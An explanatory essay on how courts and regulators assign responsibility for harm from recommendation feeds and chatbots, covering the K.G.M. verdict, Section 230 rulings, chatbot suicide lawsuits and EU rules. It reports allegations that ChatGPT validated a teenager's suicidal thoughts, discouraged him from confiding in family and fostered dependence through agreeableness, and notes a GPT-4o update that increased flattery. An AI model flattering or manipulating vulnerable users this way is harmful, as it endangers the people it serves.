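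### When a model-level test is enough

Many systems don't warrant long studies of their users. Li and colleagues accept that a tool for one isolated task needs less testing than a persistent personal adviser. If an assistant only converts recipe quantities from ounces to grams, an examiner can check its answers against the correct ones and has little reason to follow its users for a year.

A model-level test can also be enough to justify fixing or withdrawing a system. If an assistant recommends a dangerous fast to most testers, the company should fix it without waiting to find out how many users were injured. Calling the assistant safe can require much broader evidence, because passing the same test wouldn't show what happens to people who use the assistant every day.

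Some questions are only about the model, such as whether a new version flatters users more than the last one. OpenAI could have answered that question before releasing its GPT-4o update. Ibrahim and colleagues have found in a three-week trial that flattery affects people, so a company that sees flattery increase now has more reason to act without running another trial.

For the diet app, a model-level test could show that finishing five weight-loss videos fills most of a feed with dieting within a month. The company could decide to limit the videos based on that evidence alone, since it would lose little by doing so. But to claim that the current feed makes nobody ill, it needs the year-long trial.

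## How have courts and regulators assigned responsibility?

Jurors decide what happened to one person from the evidence lawyers present, and they can't order a year-long experiment comparing two feeds. The defendant is a company rather than a model, so jurors can find that the company was careless and that its carelessness contributed to the harm without deciding whether its model alone caused it. A Los Angeles jury did this in March 2026, in the first social media addiction case to reach a jury in the United States.

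### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The plaintiff, called K.G.M. in court papers, was 20 at the trial and had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. She and her mother sued Meta (which owns Instagram), Google's YouTube, TikTok and Snap. *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026) reports that they accused the companies of deliberately hooking her as a child and causing anxiety, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

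K.G.M. claimed that the companies were negligent in designing or running their platforms and in failing to warn of the danger. Her lawyers pointed to notifications, to infinite scroll, which gives a user no natural place to stop, and to autoplay, which starts the next video without the user choosing it. They also pointed to recommendation systems that keep selecting material to hold a user's attention, according to the R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*.

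The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025) rejected the companies' attempt to end the case before trial. Meta had argued that infinite scroll merely led K.G.M. to other people's content. Judge Carolyn Kuhl replied that a company can be liable for a feature that impels someone to keep consuming content, even if the content also proved harmful. K.G.M. had testified that the scrolling harmed her, and an expert was ready to testify that such features can cause injuries like hers. Kuhl also cited evidence about how Instagram had interacted with K.G.M. over time, so the jury could consider years of use.

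The claim about warnings depended on what K.G.M.'s mother would have done if she had been warned. She learned of the dangers from a television programme long after her daughter began using the apps, and she testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier. This is an unusual but-for claim because it compares using Instagram without a warning to having no phone at all.

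Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the unusual instruction that jurors received because of this law. They could hold a company liable only for harm from a feature or activity that was part of its platform's design or operation, not for letting other people's content appear on the platform or for recommending that content to K.G.M.

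The jurors could thus consider what kept K.G.M. watching, but not what the platforms chose to show her. This excluded most of the loop's first link, in which a person's clicks shape what she sees. Their verdict is not a finding that Instagram's recommender changed what K.G.M. wanted.

### The substantial-factor test

K.G.M. had to show that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in her illness. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, defines this as something that reasonable people would regard as having helped to bring about the harm. A remote or trivial contribution isn't enough, but the factor doesn't have to be the only cause. An optional last sentence adds the but-for test. Judges leave that sentence out when two independent causes would each have been enough to produce the harm, as with the two hunters.

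In most cases, then, courts and regulators test a company's conduct against the weak claim about the model, with a minimum size added. Someone who thinks the strong claim is false can still conclude that the conduct meets this test.

Meta mainly argued that K.G.M. had other troubles, pointing to her turbulent home life and saying that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. The defence suggested that alleged verbal and physical abuse by her parents had caused her difficulties, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026). YouTube argued that it is closer to television than to social media, and produced data showing that K.G.M. had watched Shorts, its endlessly scrolling short videos, for an average of one minute a day.

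The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a standard jury instruction, says that a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in the harm remains responsible for it, even if someone or something else contributed substantially too. Meta's argument could therefore succeed only if K.G.M. would have been just as ill without Instagram, or if Instagram's contribution was trivial. If abuse at home made her more vulnerable to the app, that would help explain why the app harmed her, but Meta would still be liable.

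On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found against both companies. It answered yes to seven questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta and gave the same answers about YouTube. It found that each company had been negligent in design or operation and that this negligence was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm. It also found that each should have known of a danger to minors that users wouldn't recognise, that each had failed to warn them adequately, and that this failure was also a substantial factor in her harm.

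The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensatory damages and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. It also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and awarded another $3 million in punitive damages, split in the same proportion. In total, Meta owed $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million.

### What the 70 and 30 per cent divide

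These percentages divide responsibility only between Meta and YouTube. That is a much narrower task than dividing a harm among all its causes, which earlier proved so hard to justify. The *Verdict Form* for damages has one line for Meta, one for YouTube and an instruction that the total must be 100 per cent. It has no line for K.G.M., her parents, TikTok or Snap, so the jurors couldn't assign a share to any of them. The 70 per cent is Meta's share of what the two companies were jointly responsible for, rather than its share of everything that made K.G.M. ill.

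If the form had included a line for her family, the jurors might have put 40 per cent on it. Dividing the rest in the same proportion would have given Meta 42 per cent and YouTube 18, although neither company's conduct would have been any different. Both would then have owed less for non-financial losses such as distress, because California makes each defendant pay only its own share of those losses, rather than following the common rule that each wrongdoer owes the whole amount.

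The form also doesn't record the jurors' reasons. They may have thought that Instagram was more harmful, that Meta was more at fault, or just that K.G.M. had used Instagram more, so the split doesn't measure the two algorithms' effects.

### The appeals and the next cases

Both companies asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. YouTube's lawyers argued that K.G.M. had directly targeted speech by attacking likes, notifications and curated feeds, according to *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). Kuhl refused on 9 June. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features harmed K.G.M. regardless of any content on it. She made a similar finding about YouTube, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google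 Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Her ruling means that the evidence could support the jury's conclusion, not that she necessarily agreed with it.

Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said YouTube planned to appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, law professor Eric Goldman lists grounds the companies could use, including that product liability law developed around physical products and physical injuries, and that K.G.M.'s lawyers did not cleanly prove causation in someone with earlier trauma.

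Calvert also cites the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky's objection that all media try to keep their audience, for instance with cliffhangers in novels and television series. The natural reply is that a novel, unlike a recommender, doesn't adapt to each reader as they read. K.G.M.'s lawyers could make little use of that reply because the jurors had been told to ignore which content the platforms recommended.

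K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides judge what thousands of similar claims are worth. The next bellwether ended without a verdict because all four defendants settled. It covered the claims of two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., who blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits. They had settled with TikTok and YouTube before jury selection began in late October 2026. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. two days after jury selection started (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). Snap then settled too (Jones, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2 November 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers expected the next bellwether trials to begin in March 2027.

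A settlement shows what a company would pay to avoid a trial, but it doesn't establish causation. By early November, no second jury in the Los Angeles litigation had ruled on the theory that succeeded for K.G.M.

American states have brought a different kind of case, about what a company did to the public. A New Mexico jury found in March that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection laws and set a penalty of $375 million. In August a judge added $567 million after ruling that the company was a "public nuisance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is social media addiction real?* (2026). In claims like these, the state doesn't have to show how a particular child became ill.

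On 18 August, 29 states went to trial against Meta in federal court in Oakland, California, seeking as much as $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Why social media giants are on trial in the US* (2026). Meta had argued beforehand that the case should fail because the main manuals for diagnosing mental disorders don't recognise social media addiction. That argument challenges the word "addiction" more than the harm. The jury in K.G.M.'s case compensated her for anxiety, depression and self-harm, which doctors can diagnose whatever they call her use of Instagram.

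Later in August, Meta reached settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state and territory and agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. Jones adds that $5 billion of the sum depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube.

### Separating design from content

Under Section 230, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Anyone who sues over a feed therefore has a strong reason to blame how it works rather than the posts in it.

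A product's design is sometimes easy to separate from the publishing of users' posts. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, which the R Street Institute discusses, a Snapchat filter displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. The plaintiffs alleged that the filter and a reward system together encouraged dangerous driving. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product didn't depend on its role in publishing what users posted.

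One way to test whether a feature itself causes harm is to imagine it with different content. Infinite scroll might keep a child awake whether it shows dancing or cookery videos. Personalised ranking fails this test because it only chooses the content. The R Street Institute makes this point against extending the K.G.M. theory, warning that plaintiffs could get around Section 230 by calling any publishing decision a design defect.

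The woman in the invented case would have trouble here, because her main complaint is that the app filled her feed with dieting videos after she finished a few about weight loss. If a judge told the jury to disregard what the app recommended, she would have to argue that autoplay and endless scrolling made her ill regardless of what the videos were about, which isn't what happened to her. The instruction removes from the case the adaptive part of the system, which people usually have in mind when they blame the algorithm.

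Appeals courts disagree about whether ranking counts as the platform's own expression or that of the people who made the posts. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after attempting a dangerous "challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her without her searching for it. As the Daily Journal explains, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that TikTok's algorithm was the company's own expressive activity, so Section 230 did not bar the claims. The ruling allowed the case to continue but didn't establish that the algorithm caused her death.

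The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms* (2025). A white supremacist murdered the plaintiff's father and eight other people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. She claimed that Facebook's algorithm helped radicalise the killer. The court held that Section 230 barred her negligence and product liability claims because arranging and sorting other people's posts is part of publishing them, like a newspaper's decision about which stories to put first.

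The Third and Fourth Circuits both treated ranking as something the platform does. The Third Circuit concluded that the company can therefore be held responsible for it, while the Fourth Circuit concluded that ranking is editorial work that Section 230 protects.

A third view appeared in August 2026, when Judge Edward Davila declined to block a California law restricting algorithmic feeds for minors without parental consent. Several platforms had claimed that the law violated their First Amendment right to free speech. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a note by a law firm, quotes the judge's comparison of a personalised feed to "a mirror" that shows users their own perceived interests. On this view, the platform expresses nothing of its own through the feed. Crowell points out that this may help the platforms elsewhere, since a feed made up only of other people's speech looks like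 something Section 230 should cover. The ruling is under appeal.

A mirror doesn't change the person who looks into it, so comparing a feed to a mirror leaves out any part the feed played in forming the interests it reflects. The comparison may be good enough for deciding whose message a feed carries, which was the question before Davila, but it would be a poor guide to what caused a user's harm.

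### Claims against chatbot companies

Section 230 protects online services from many claims over information that somebody else provided. An assistant writes its own replies, so its owner can't easily use that defense. Chatbot companies have relied more on the First Amendment and on arguing that their products didn't cause the harm.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that Character.AI had designed its characters to seem human and to draw children into intense relationships, and that her son's attachment to one of them contributed to his death. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas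 its characters expressed. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether her allegations were true.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, validated his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. They also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependence, partly through its memory and tendency to agree. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November. It said that Adam had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

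OpenAI argues that Adam was already at risk and that he got around its safeguards. The first argument concerns causation and resembles Meta's argument about K.G.M.'s home life, so OpenAI would have to show more than that other causes existed. The second concerns Adam's own conduct. Under comparative fault, courts can reduce damages when the injured person was also at fault, and the R Street Institute expects this to remain a strong defence for AI companies. The defence is strongest when a user repeatedly and deliberately defeats a real safeguard, and weaker if the company could foresee that a distressed teenager would try to get around it and doing so was easy.

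Separating design from content is hard for assistants too. The R Street Institute observes that almost everything an AI system does reflects decisions about its design, including its training, instructions, memory and interface. A plaintiff could therefore call any sentence a design defect, while a company could argue that its design choices are all speech. But the institute accepts that a company marketing a chatbot as a companion will have trouble denying responsibility for reliance it could foresee.

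### Risk duties in the European Union

American courts mostly act after an injury. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to look for dangers beforehand. Under Article 34, they must assess the "systemic risks" that stem from the service's design or functioning, including its algorithms, or from the way people use it. They must do this at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact. The risks include harm to minors, public health and people's physical and mental well-being. Under Article 35, the services must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, which can include redesigning the interface or changing the recommender.

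These articles require the company to make a broad assessment that includes how people use its service, but they place the duties on the company alone and don't make users responsible for the result. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover without proving that the service made any particular person ill.

In February 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. Unlike K.G.M.'s jury, the Commission could count the recommender itself among the harmful features. It said that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as the time minors spend on the app at night. It also found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss,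 and suggested that the company might have to change the basic design of its service. TikTok rejected the findings. A preliminary finding doesn't establish a breach, and the company has the chance to respond.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and if it causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

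The first of these bans applies a but-for test to the decision, but for the injury it requires only a reasonable likelihood. It covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, and the Act's introductory notes say that a company needn't have intended the harm. They also suggest that intent to distort behaviour may be hard to presume when the distortion comes from outside factors the company couldn't control or foresee. A feed that only ranks videos by expected watch time would be a doubtful case. Somebody would have to show that such ranking is a manipulative technique or that it exploits one of the listed vulnerabilities, which don't include the woman's bad January.

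| Rule | What a court or regulator judges | Causal link it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, as in K.G.M. | One company's design and operation of a service, as one user experienced it | A substantial factor in her harm |
| State claims such as New Mexico's | A company's conduct towards the public | No link to a particular person's illness |
| Section 230 | Whether a claim treats the company as the publisher of someone else's content | None, since it can end a case before anyone examines causation |
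| Chatbot lawsuits | A product's design and its conversations with one user | A legal cause of that user's injury |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | A very large service across the EU, including how people use it | A risk that stems from the service or its use |
| AI Act, Article 5 | A technique that an AI system uses on people | A decision the person would not otherwise have made, and actual or reasonably likely significant harm |

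If the woman lived in the EU and the app were large enough, the European Commission could order the company to limit diet videos without proving that they made her ill. She would receive nothing from any fine. She could claim compensation under the Digital Services Act in a national court, but she would have to prove that the company's breach of the Act caused her loss.
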